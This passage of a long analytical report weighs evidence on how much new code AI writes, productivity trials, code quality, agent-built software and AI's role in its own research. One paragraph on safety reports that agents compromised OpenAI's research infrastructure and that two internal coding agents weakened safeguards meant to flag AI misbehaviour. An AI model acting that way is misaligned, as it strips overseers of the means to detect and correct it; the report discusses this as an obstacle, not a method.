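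| Sonar, in EconoTimes | Code that AI generated or significantly assisted, by respondents' estimates | 2025 | 42% | Too high for authorship, too low for heavy users' output |
| JetBrains, in Cross | New code that AI generated | 2026 | 47% | Either way |

Machines now write most new code at leading technology companies. Google's true share would be below half only if a third of the code it credits to AI were human work. Some of it may be, but a company that can inspect its own records seems unlikely to overcount by that much. Airbnb, Snap and Chime have also reported shares of 60% or more. Microsoft's chief executive gave a lower figure, 20–30%, in April 2025, but Google's was also only about 30% then.

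Machines wrote less than half of new public code at the end of 2024. If the ratio of machine-written to human-written Python in the United States then grew ninefold in 18 months, as Google's did, the machine-written share would have been about 79% by mid-2026. The real figure is probably lower, because volunteers have no employer pushing them to use agents and some projects refuse machine-written contributions. Still, it seems more likely than not that machines now write at least half of new public code, since a single agent's visible marks appeared on more than a sixth of the pull requests sampled in June. Confirming that would require running an updated detector on 2026 code.

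The worldwide share depends mostly on ordinary companies. Suppose technology companies with a machine-written share like Google's produce a fifth of all new code, and machines write 80% of that fifth. Machines would then have to write 42.5% of everybody else's code to reach half of the total (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.425 = 0.5). The survey figures of 42% and 47% are close to that, but the surveys included some programmers at technology companies, so the share among the rest may be lower. If only merged code counts, the worldwide share at the end of 2026 could be above or below half. It is probably above half if the total includes drafts, scripts that people run once, and programs that non-programmers make for themselves.

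## What trials show about speed and quality when machines write the code

Even if machines write about half of the world's new code, they may do less than half the work of programming. A programmer who gets 100 lines from a model still has to explain what she wants, then read, test and fix the result, which can take longer than writing the lines herself. The most direct way to measure how much time AI saves is to randomly choose which tasks people may use it for, then compare how long the tasks take. METR, which also measures time horizons, has tried this twice.

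### A slowdown that felt like a speed-up

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large public software projects. On average they had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had over a million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour. The trial worked like this:

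1. Each programmer listed real tasks that the project needed, such as bugs to fix. The tasks took two hours on average.
2. The programmer forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it.
3. A simulated coin flip decided whether the programmer could use AI for that task.
4. The programmer did the work, usually while recording the screen, and submitted it for the project's normal review.
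5. The programmer reported the total time, including any changes that the reviewer asked for.

The programmers listed their tasks before the coin flip, so using AI to split one job into three or pad it with extra lines of code couldn't make them look more productive. When they could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models available from February to June 2025.

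The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts were even further off, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine-learning experts 38%.

The programmers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly closely with the real times, but they misjudged how AI affected those times. Screen recordings show that with AI they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more prompting the model, waiting for it and reading its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up what it produced.

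Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, including unreliable AI output and the size of the projects. Programmers slowed down more on tasks they already knew well. They also reported that the models missed unwritten knowledge about the project, much as Naur would have predicted.

The programmer Simon Willison suspected that participants were slow because they were still learning Cursor, which only 44% of them had used before. Nate Rush, who co-wrote the study, replied that some earlier studies had found speed-ups among people with no more experience of their tools, and that over 90% of his participants had reasonable experience with prompting. The trial also found no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of using Cursor. Learning may take longer than that, but it doesn't explain why this trial's results differ from those of the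 earlier studies.

### Why the second trial couldn't measure the gain

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ten programmers who had also taken part in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, though the confidence interval runs from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 newcomers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. In the first trial, the interval had run from 2% to 39% more time.

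METR doesn't trust the new figures, because the people and tasks that AI helps most were missing from them. Some programmers refused to take part because they would have to do half of their tasks without AI, and METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take the programmer 20 hours alone.

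Suppose a programmer has eight tasks that take 2 hours each by hand and two that take 10 hours each, or 36 hours in all. AI saves 5% on the short tasks and cuts each long one to 2 hours, so the total falls by 47% to 19.2 hours. If the programmer keeps the two long tasks out of the trial, METR will measure a saving of 5%.

Time had also become harder to record, because programmers often started an agent on one task and worked on another while they waited, so the same hour could count toward both. METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, or giving everyone the same tasks. It could also assign each programmer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI, but then even more AI enthusiasts would refuse to take part.

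METR thinks its results are probably a lower bound on the speed-up. An outside analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), raises the overall speed-up from 6% to about 20% by adjusting for the missing people and tasks, using assumptions chosen to favour a high figure.

METR's newest estimate comes from a survey of 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and founders, conducted between February and April 2026 (METR, 2026). The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. But when METR asked how much more *valuable* their work had become, the median was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how it worded the question. Gains in speed and value can differ a lot. For example, the shoe-shop programmer might use an agent to build a sales dashboard in one hour instead of sixteen, but the shop gains little if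 nobody needed a dashboard. METR suspects that confusing speed with value inflates staff estimates at Anthropic too.

Even the estimates of value may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR's own staff, who know how wrong the first trial's participants were, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven respondents gave at least two answers of tenfold or more. METR could check the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. The median respondent recalled a 1.3-fold gain for March 2025, when the first trial was measuring a slowdown in a different group of people.

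### Studies that found gains

Other experiments had already found that AI saves time. In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), Paradis, Grey and colleagues gave 96 Google engineers the same complex task. Those with AI features took about 21% less time, though the margin of error was wide. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) summarises three field experiments by Cui and colleagues, in which 4,867 developers completed 26% more tasks with AI, and the less experienced developers gained more.

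The best evidence about coding agents in a large company comes from *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, in which Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) followed engineers at Microsoft from January to April 2026. They studied engineers who had used Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in one week of January. They predicted how many pull requests these adopters would have merged without the tools, based on the output of engineers who had never tried either. The adopters merged 24% more than predicted. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis with a false adoption date three months earlier and correctly found almost no effect.

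The gain didn't fade over the four months. It came on top of any gain from the AI code completion and chat that Microsoft had offered these engineers for years. Murphy-Hill and colleagues also compared each engineer's weeks with one another. Engineers merged 50% more pull requests in weeks when they used agents on five or more days than in weeks when they didn't use them, but people may use agents most in weeks when the work suits them.

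Murphy-Hill and colleagues work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools and owns GitHub. They found about twice as large a gain for Copilot CLI as for Claude Code. In public code, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found a much larger gain for Claude Code than for GitHub's comparable agent. The difference between products probably depends a good deal on who chooses each one.

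| Study | Tools | Work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paradis and colleagues | Google's AI features, 2024 | One set task | About 21% less time |
| Cui and colleagues | Code completion | Normal work | 26% more tasks |
| Becker and colleagues | Cursor with Claude, early 2025 | Own tasks in familiar, mature code | 19% more time |
| METR's follow-up, returning programmers | Agents, from August 2025 | Own tasks | 18% less time, unreliable |
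| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Command-line agents, early 2026 | Normal work at Microsoft | 24% more merged pull requests |

The kind of task explains part of the disagreement. On a set task, nobody starts with special knowledge, so a model trained on a great deal of code has an advantage. By contrast, the developers in METR's first trial had known their code for five years, and their projects had strict standards.

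Long experience is a less convincing explanation, because the longest-serving engineers at Microsoft, like the newest, gained more than those in between. But years at a company aren't the same as years with one piece of code, so familiarity with the code could still matter.

Better tools probably explain more. Demirer and colleagues followed programmers who adopted Claude Code soon after its release. Their extra output stayed fairly stable for months, then rose sharply when Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, in late 2025. The ten people who took part in both METR trials also went from a slowdown to an apparent speed-up within about a year.

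### What happens when writing code costs nothing

Suppose a programmer works 40 hours a week and spends 12 of them, or 30%, writing code. If a model writes all of her code instantly, it takes over only that 30% of her work. The same work now takes her 28 hours, so she is 1/(1 − 0.3) ≈ 1.4 times as fast. This is the arithmetic behind Brooks's cap.

The rest depends on what happens to her other hours. For these, the table uses assumed starting values of 10 hours for testing and debugging, 6 for reviewing code, and 12 for design, meetings and deciding what to build.

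| Situation | Writing | Debugging | Review | Design and decisions | Total hours | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 12 | 10 | 6 | 12 | 40 | 1 |
| Writing is free | 0 | 10 | 6 | 12 | 28 | 1.4 |
| Writing is free, but review takes twice as long | 0 | 10 | 12 | 12 | 34 | 1.2 |
| Writing is free, and debugging and review take half as long | 0 | 5 | 3 | 12 | 20 | 2 |
| Writing, debugging and review are all free | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 3.3 |

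If the extra code makes review take three times as long, the total returns to 40 hours and the gain disappears. Automating debugging and review as well raises the gain from 1.4 to 3.3 times. Machines then do 70% of her original work, and because she no longer checks the software, she needs another way to know that it is right.

Real projects show a similar pattern. Demirer and colleagues compared more than 100,000 GitHub users who adopted AI tools with similar users from a year earlier. They estimated the combined effect of code completion, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone. Adopters changed about 17 times as many lines of code, but made only 2.8 times as many commits, opened 2.5 times as many pull requests and worked on 1.5 times as many projects. They published only 1.3 times as many releases, the packaged versions that users install.

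Some of these increases may come from people adopting new tools when they are about to be busy anyway. Commits also rose by 23% after people adopted Docker, a popular non-AI tool, though that is far less than the rise after AI adoption. The number of releases may understate progress, because one release can contain more improvements than the last.

Demirer and colleagues used a formula from economics to describe how the gain shrinks between stages. Let X be the code coming from one stage and H the human effort at the next, each as a multiple of its old level. If both have equal weight, which is a simplification, the output of the next stage is

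Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The power of −3 comes from their estimate that the elasticity of substitution between code and human effort is 0.25, which means extra code is a poor substitute for effort. If the amount of code doubles and human effort stays the same, output rises by 21%. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. The insurer's programmer can do better because she moves the hours she saves on writing code to the later stages.

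Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared firms that adopted AI early with those that adopted it late or not at all, using data on 718 firms from 2021 to March 2026. Agents raised lines of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%, but the number of finished tasks didn't rise significantly, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12%. Reviews took longer, involved more comments and more often ended with a request for changes. Larger tasks would have hidden a real gain, but Chen and Stratton found no sign that tasks had grown.

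### Whether maintainers would accept the code

Review time depends partly on the quality of the code. Developers often test coding models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from public projects. A model passes a problem if its patch, or proposed change, makes the automated tests succeed. A project's maintainers, who decide which changes to merge, may want more than passing tests.

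METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of those projects to review 296 machine-written patches as they normally would, without telling them who had written each one. It also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers approved only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 68% to get an adjusted score. A model with 34% of its patches approved would score 50%.

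After this adjustment, about half of the machine-written patches that passed the tests were not good enough to merge. Some had poor style or ignored the project's standards, some broke other code, and some didn't fix the problem at all. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the patches than when automated tests did.

The comparison put the models at a disadvantage because they couldn't respond to a reviewer's comments and try again, as a human contributor normally can. However, METR told the maintainers not to expect new tests with each patch, which worked in the models' favor. Better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025.

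Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that the tests in such benchmarks often check for one particular change and can reject other valid solutions. METR found this in only one of the 27 problems it checked, so overly strict tests can't account for much of the gap.

A program can pass its tests and still be wrong in a way only a specialist would notice. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) describes a physicist who supervised an agent writing scientific software and caught a physically invalid calculation that had passed the numerical tests.

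### Reverts, security flaws and survival

Problems can also appear after a project accepts the code. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) studied 37,623 pull requests on GitHub from December 2024 to July 2025 and checked which merged changes the projects reversed within 90 days. The projects reversed 11.5% of the human changes, 6.1% of those by OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% of those by Devin, an agent that works largely alone. The rates for Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code were statistically indistinguishable from the human rate.

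These figures cover only code that passed review. The projects had merged about three-quarters of the human pull requests but only 43% of Copilot's, so reviewers had already rejected a lot of weak machine-written code. People may also give agents easier tasks, which could explain some of Codex's good result.

Kraishan also searched the new code for suspicious patterns, such as a password written directly into a program. These appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the human ones. The rate for Claude Code was 9.5%, but its typical pull request was nearly ten times as long as a human one, and the difference per line was negligible. A pattern search doesn't show whether an attacker could exploit a flaw, and it misses flaws that depend on how several parts of a program work together.

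*Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a study in which 45% of machine-written samples failed security tests, and another that found a detectable weakness in 12.1% of 7,703 public files that people had credited to AI. These figures show that people should check such code before running it, but they don't show whether it is worse than human code, because they don't include the human rate on the same work. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) describes the direct comparisons so far as small and fragmented.

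Researchers also disagree about how long machine-written code lasts before somebody changes it. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) describes two earlier studies with different results. One found that human-written lines last longer, while the other found no significant difference but 49% more defect-fixing changes to agents' code. To find out why the results differed, Rahman and colleagues followed 854,139 lines in 215 projects and analysed them in 88 ways.

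Code from agents that people supervise, mostly Copilot, tended to last longer than human code under nearly every method. The result for Devin depended on the statistical method. Of 22 analyses across projects, 15 found that its code changed sooner than human code when they treated every line as separate evidence, but only 3 did when they allowed for lines in the same project changing together. If one project reformats 10,000 of Devin's lines in an afternoon, the first method counts that single decision as 10,000 signs that Devin's code doesn't last.

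Rahman and colleagues also found that the apparent excess of defect fixes depends on how researchers decide what counts as a fix. Under every method, people made most of the later changes to the agents' code. The share of a project's code written by machines can therefore rise while people still do most of the project's maintenance.

Whether code survives is only a rough measure of its quality. Code can last because it is good, because nobody uses it, or because nobody understands it well enough to change it. *The Customer Is the Builder* mentions a study in which an early gain in speed came with a lasting increase in complexity. That complexity could slow later changes even if every line works.

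### Old tools and flattering measures

Someone who thinks AI already does much of the work of programming can argue that the trials are out of date. METR measured its slowdown with tools from early 2025, and Kraishan's and Rahman's projects used agents from about the same time, although both studies appeared in autumn 2026. METR's best measured time horizon has since passed 16 hours. People who now refuse to work without AI may also know something that a trial can't show if they don't take part.

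More recent data gives this argument some support. The research group Epoch AI estimated the effort behind each day's work by 41 contributors to the public code of Codex. The share of days that represented at least 24 hours of effort rose from 1% in late 2025 to 8% in spring 2026. Epoch AI considers this suggestive, but the estimates can't show how long the same people would have needed without AI.

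Measures of output may make AI look better than it is. In METR's first trial, programmers using AI wrote 47% more lines for the same forecast amount of work, but the work took 19% longer. Measured by lines per hour, they would have looked about 24% more productive (1.47/1.19). Some of those lines may have been useful extras, such as tests. But the same trial showed that programmers can't reliably judge their own speed, and some may refuse to give up AI because it makes work less tiring.

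Pull requests are a better measure than lines of code, but people can split one change into several pull requests. Finished products are a better measure still, and they show the smallest gains. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four marketplaces they examined, but no increase in the use of new apps during the apps' first three months. Dubach's *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* reports that Google's DORA research programme links AI use to both faster delivery and less stable software.

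The sceptic has the stronger case for the period up to spring 2026. AI was probably saving most programmers time by then, but in the large studies finished work had grown by tens of per cent at most, while machines were writing more than 40% of code, according to surveys. For the present, the argument that the studies tested old tools is stronger, because none covers agents released since the summer. A new trial could settle the question if METR can find enough programmers still willing to work without AI.

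## Software built without human-written code, and AI that writes the software of AI

Most programmers in those trials still typed some of their code. In February 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each described a project in which agents wrote the entire program. Engineers ran both projects, so neither meets the whole-project reading of BT's forecast. The projects are also weak evidence for the literal forecast that computers would write *their own* software. OpenAI has published better evidence on that by measuring how much of its AI research its agents can do.

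### A compiler by sixteen agents

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for the programming language C in two weeks. The compiler has 100,000 lines and cost just under $20,000 in model usage. It can translate Linux, the operating system on most web servers, into instructions for three families of processor, and it passes 99% of the tests in most of the test suites Carlini tried. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, had produced a working compiler that couldn't handle any large real program.

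The agents worked like this:

1. A short script started each agent in its own copy of the project, with instructions to break the problem into small pieces and keep going.
2. The agent picked a task and saved a text file naming it, so that no other agent would take it.
3. It wrote and tested the code, combined its changes with the other agents' work and deleted the file.
4. The script started a new session, which had no information about the project except the code and notes that earlier sessions had left.

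No agent managed the others. Carlini supplied the goal and some of the design, but he spent most of his effort on the tests and the agents' working environment, because an agent with faulty tests will solve the wrong problem. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added stricter automatic checks on every change.

The agents got stuck on Linux because all 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler that people have developed since the 1980s. For example, GCC might compile all of Linux except 64 randomly chosen files, which Claude's compiler handles. If Linux then runs, those 64 files are fine. If it crashes, GCC takes over half of them and the test is repeated. Six halvings are enough to find a single faulty file. Each agent could test a different set of files, so the agents could fix different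 bugs at the same time.

This method requires a compiler that already works, which a team building something new doesn't have. C compilers are also unusually well documented. Carlini gave the agents no internet access, but the model's pre-training data presumably included the code of several compilers. In a review quoted by Willison, Chris Lattner, who created some of the most widely used compiler software, said the agents' compiler resembles "a competent textbook implementation", of the kind a strong team of undergraduates might produce.

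The compiler also had faults that Carlini tried hard to fix but could not fully resolve. On ordinary PC processors, Linux starts with a small piece of code that must fit in 32 kilobytes. Claude's compiler produced over 60 kilobytes, so GCC compiles that code instead. The programs Claude's compiler produces are less efficient than GCC's, even with GCC's optimisation turned off. IBM's Fortran group would have considered this a failure, since their goal was compiled code as efficient as code written by hand. Carlini thought the project had nearly reached the limits of Opus 4.6, but Anthropic has since released much stronger models.

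### A million lines that nobody typed

Ryan Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, described a larger project at OpenAI. A harness is everything around a model that lets it work as an agent, such as its tools, tests and instructions. Starting from an empty project in late August 2025, three engineers, later seven, had Codex write every line of an internal product, including its tests and documentation. Five months later, the product had about a million lines of code and hundreds of users within the company. Lopopolo doesn't say what the project cost or what the product does, so outsiders can't judge how hard it was to build. He estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long, but METR's first trial showed that programmers can badly misjudge such savings.

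The team merged about 1,500 pull requests, an average of 3.5 per engineer per day. That implies about 430 engineer-days of work, with 2,300 lines of code per engineer per day. An engineer reading 300 lines an hour would need nearly eight hours a day just to read that code. The team therefore had agents do almost all of the code review and made human review optional.

The engineers decided what to build, turned users' comments into requirements and checked the results. When Codex failed, they asked what it lacked and had it build the missing tool. For example, they made it possible for Codex to open the product in a browser, so it could record a video of a bug, fix the bug and record a second video of the product working. They also imposed a strict structure on the code, with automatic checks whose error messages included instructions for correcting violations.

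Progress was slow at first because the agents had too few tools and too little structure. The team put all its guidance into one long file, which took up space the model needed for the task and soon went out of date. A file of about 100 lines that pointed to other documents worked better. Codex also copied bad patterns it found in the project, and the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up. They later wrote down general rules and set background agents to look for violations.

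The team was trying to write down what Naur called the theory of the program. Lopopolo notes that an agent can't see a decision made in a chat unless somebody records it in the project. *Harness Engineering*, a commentary on the website of the programmer Martin Fowler, expresses doubt that a harness can capture everything an experienced developer contributes. Five months is too short to tell, because the programs Naur described died after their original teams broke up, and the OpenAI team was still together and growing. Lopopolo doesn't know whether the design will stay coherent over several years.

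Later in 2026, research groups used agents on scientific software in eight projects described in The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software but can't judge*. One project rebuilt STAR, a program of more than 20,000 lines that matches genetic sequences to their places in a genome and that nobody actively maintains. The new version gave a different result for fewer than 0.2% of test sequences. Another project combined 15 quality-control tools in one program and cut a job from over 15 hours to 15 minutes. But the agents couldn't reliably judge whether results were scientifically correct. The STAR project could compare its results with the old version's, as Carlini could with GCC's, but Lopopolo's team had to decide for itself what the right behaviour was.

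### How much OpenAI's researchers use agents

None of these programs helps to train or run an AI model, as the own-software reading of BT's forecast requires.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, measured how much the company's research staff use agents. In mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this means 24.8 hours of running time per eight-hour human day, spread over several agents at once. Before June, agents ran for less time than people worked.

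By October the average was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). If researchers work five days in seven, that is about 8 agent-workdays for each human workday, more than twice the August figure.

Running time measures effort, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end still adds a full workday to the total. Spending is a similarly limited measure. The median researcher's daily use rose from just over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October at list prices, but part of that rise may come from a switch to more expensive models.

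Researchers' behaviour is better evidence that the agents are useful. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help colleagues whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. In a survey of 101 staff, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team to keep the best agents for three months. If six people with agents would do as well as ten without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive (10/6), though this estimate relies on answers to a hypothetical question.

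### What OpenAI counts as a success

For the September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to judge whether other agents had done what researchers asked. It grouped tasks by how long a person would probably need for them. It excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain and left out any point on its graphs based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

Leaving out uncertain outcomes can change the success rate considerably. Suppose the classifier examines 100 tasks and finds 40 successes, 30 failures and 30 unclear cases. The published rate would be 57% (40/70), but the true rate could be from 40% to 70%. Unclear cases are probably most common in open-ended research, so the September rates are more reliable for tasks with a definite result, such as fixing a crash.

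In that report, a task could also count as a success if a person had helped the agent. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An intervention might be as small as telling the agent that it was reading the wrong error log, but the agent might have failed without it.

OpenAI's follow-up of 18 November, again called *Research acceleration*, counts tasks that agents completed on their own. The estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. The figures use an updated method, so they don't continue the September series, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

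Between August and mid-October, the rates varied widely by type of work. Two of the rates in the table come from the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Task | Completed without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
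| Writing the code that runs models and delivers their answers | 25% |

Agents were worst at the last two tasks, which are the closest to a model writing its own software. Monitoring a run mostly means watching for known signs of trouble, whereas delivery code has to be correct and very fast on specialised chips. Building an environment is much like the work Carlini and Lopopolo's team had to do for their agents.

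An engineer can correct an agent five times without typing any of the code, so a success rate of 25% doesn't mean that people type the other 75%. Claude can therefore write more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code and still need frequent help.

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate, which could raise the overall success rate even if the agents had not improved. Suppose agents succeed at 70% of monitoring tasks and 20% of coding tasks all year. If monitoring grows from a tenth of the tasks in March to half in October, the overall rate rises from 25% to 45%. Delegating harder work would lower the rate.

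Agents often fail even at short tasks. In October the odds of success were 46 to 54 for two-to-four-hour tasks and 35 to 65 for tasks about twice as long, so doubling the length cut the odds by about 37%. If the same rate holds for shorter tasks, agents would reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes. Naam arrives at a similar figure for OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear requests and broken tools, and about nine minutes for Google. METR's best 80% time horizon is over three hours. Part of the gap is probably because benchmark tasks have clear instructions, while researchers' messages to agents are often unclear.

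### What designing a successor would take

Pearson expected that by 2015 AI would be speeding up the development of later AI, a feedback loop that AI researchers now call recursive self-improvement. A system that designed its own successor would have to decide which ideas to try, judge the results, and choose when to use a large amount of computing power on a full training run, all of which people at OpenAI still did in September.

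OpenAI sorted its agents' output using a classification from Epoch AI that divides AI research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. High-level planning accounted for a minimal share of the tokens. But token counts understate planning, because a decision to double the size of a training run takes one sentence, while carrying it out may take thousands of lines of code.

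In interviews, OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the core ideas they named behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, some pre-training researchers developed ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights, and another had the main idea but couldn't get it to work well until Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. One researcher had "no confidence" that people's advantage would last.

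Even with better ideas, agents would need to tell which ones deserved more work. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay on a Princeton-led study, describes a direct test of this. The team gave leading agents the main research questions from two unpublished AI papers, along with thousands of dollars of computing and six days. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

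The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. Within a day they gave up their most ambitious goals, and they never fundamentally changed course. Their own automated reviews found many of the problems the experts later raised, and the agents responded by adding caveats. They stopped with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew a machine had written them and may have preferred their own approach. The failures do match what OpenAI's staff reported. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, agents' work can look finished and still need a lot of correction.

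If the feedback loop were already strong, models should be improving much faster. The evidence is mixed. Leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. That is about 17% faster than Epoch AI's own estimate of 14 points a year for the period starting in late 2024, though OpenAI researchers' agents ran for 11 times as long each day in October as in May.

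METR found a much larger acceleration at Anthropic, 1.9 times the earlier rate, and attributed most of it to AI. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) gives the confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8 and notes that the estimate did not come from a controlled experiment. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. Both explanations could be partly right, because a company that finds its agents useful will also spend more on them.

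Safety is a separate obstacle, because a company may not want to give agents the freedom they would need. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down a training service after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It also paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. In October it reported that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI. An agent that designs future models would have many more opportunities to weaken safeguards, and its work would be harder for people to check.

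OpenAI nevertheless aimed to have an "automated research intern" by September 2026 and, by its own measurements, succeeded. It defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition sets no minimum success rate. If success rates keep falling with task length as they did in October, agents would complete only about one in six three-day tasks without help. That is compatible with the goal, which allows for human direction, but well short of what a company would expect from a human intern after a few months.

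OpenAI next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, later than the AI Futures Project's forecasters expect one. This goal also fails Tetlock's clairvoyance test, because OpenAI hasn't said what the system must be able to do or how reliably. The company describes a researcher that works under human supervision, so even if it meets the date, people could still choose what to build and when to release it. OpenAI admits it doesn't know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that on the same weekend the company announced its progress towards the 2028 target, its chief scientist called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily.

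## What models know compared with people: storage estimates and expert exams

BT also predicted that machine knowledge would exceed human knowledge by 2016–2020. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, thinks something like this has already happened. He has said in several interviews that a chatbot knows hundreds or thousands of times more than any one person. Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying that OpenAI's GPT-4 knows "hundreds of times more", and MIT Sloan reported that he put the figure at a thousand.

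In a television interview that Digital Scholarship reproduces, Hinton said that the biggest chatbots had about a trillion connections and the human brain about 100 trillion. He thought that chatbots still knew far more than a person, so they probably had a better way of getting knowledge into their connections. This argument assumes that chatbots know more, so it won't persuade anyone who doubts that.

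He has also said that a model could come to know so much because identical copies of it can learn from different material and share the results at once. He told the BBC, in comments quoted in another Fortune article (2023), that it was as if 10,000 people all knew whatever any one of them had learned. People have to teach each other slowly, as when a physicist helps a friend understand quantum mechanics.

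Hinton claims only that chatbots know more in total than any one person, a standard that is easier to meet than beating specialists at their own subjects. In a conversation with Jon Stewart that The Singju Post transcribed, he said that a friend who knows a lot about some subject is "probably a bit better" than the model.

### How much a person remembers

Testing a claim like "a thousand times more" requires a unit of knowledge. One such unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a wedding guest can remember which of eight strangers sat next to her, she has kept at least three bits, because three such questions can single out one person in eight (2³ = 8).

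The psychologist Thomas Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, estimated that a normal adult remembers about a billion bits from experience. That is 125 megabytes, or roughly a minute or two of phone video. He got similar answers in several ways. In one, he took experiments in which people read text or looked at pictures, and calculated from later tests how much they had kept. The rate was roughly two bits a second, which adds up to about 2.9 billion bits over 70 years of 16-hour days, before subtracting what people forget. In another, he started from things adults can do from memory and calculated how much information those tasks require.

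Other estimates start from the brain's physical structure, usually by counting the synapses, somewhere between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵, and assuming that each holds a few bits. Merkle describes this method in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* but prefers Landauer's approach because nobody knows how many synapses contribute to memory.

The two methods measure different things, and people confuse them. A teaching slide from the University of Central Arkansas cites Landauer's paper for a memory capacity of 10¹² to 10¹⁵ bits, at least a thousand times his estimate of what people remember. Landauer titled a follow-up paper *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988). Using capacity instead of what people remember can reverse the comparison with a machine. If each of the brain's 100 trillion connections holds two bits, the brain can hold 100 times as much as a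 model with a trillion connections that also hold two bits each. Hinton's claim can be right only if it is about what people have learned.

### How many facts fit in a model

Researchers can measure a model's storage more directly, because they control everything it reads. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, did so with invented people:

1. They generated biographies of up to 20 million people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work.
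2. They picked nearly all of these at random, so a model couldn't work out one from another and had to store them.
3. They turned the facts into English sentences, usually in many different wordings, and trained models from scratch on nothing else.
4. They tested how well each model predicted the facts, and calculated the fewest bits it must have stored to do that well.
5. They divided the result by the model's number of parameters, which is another name for its weights.

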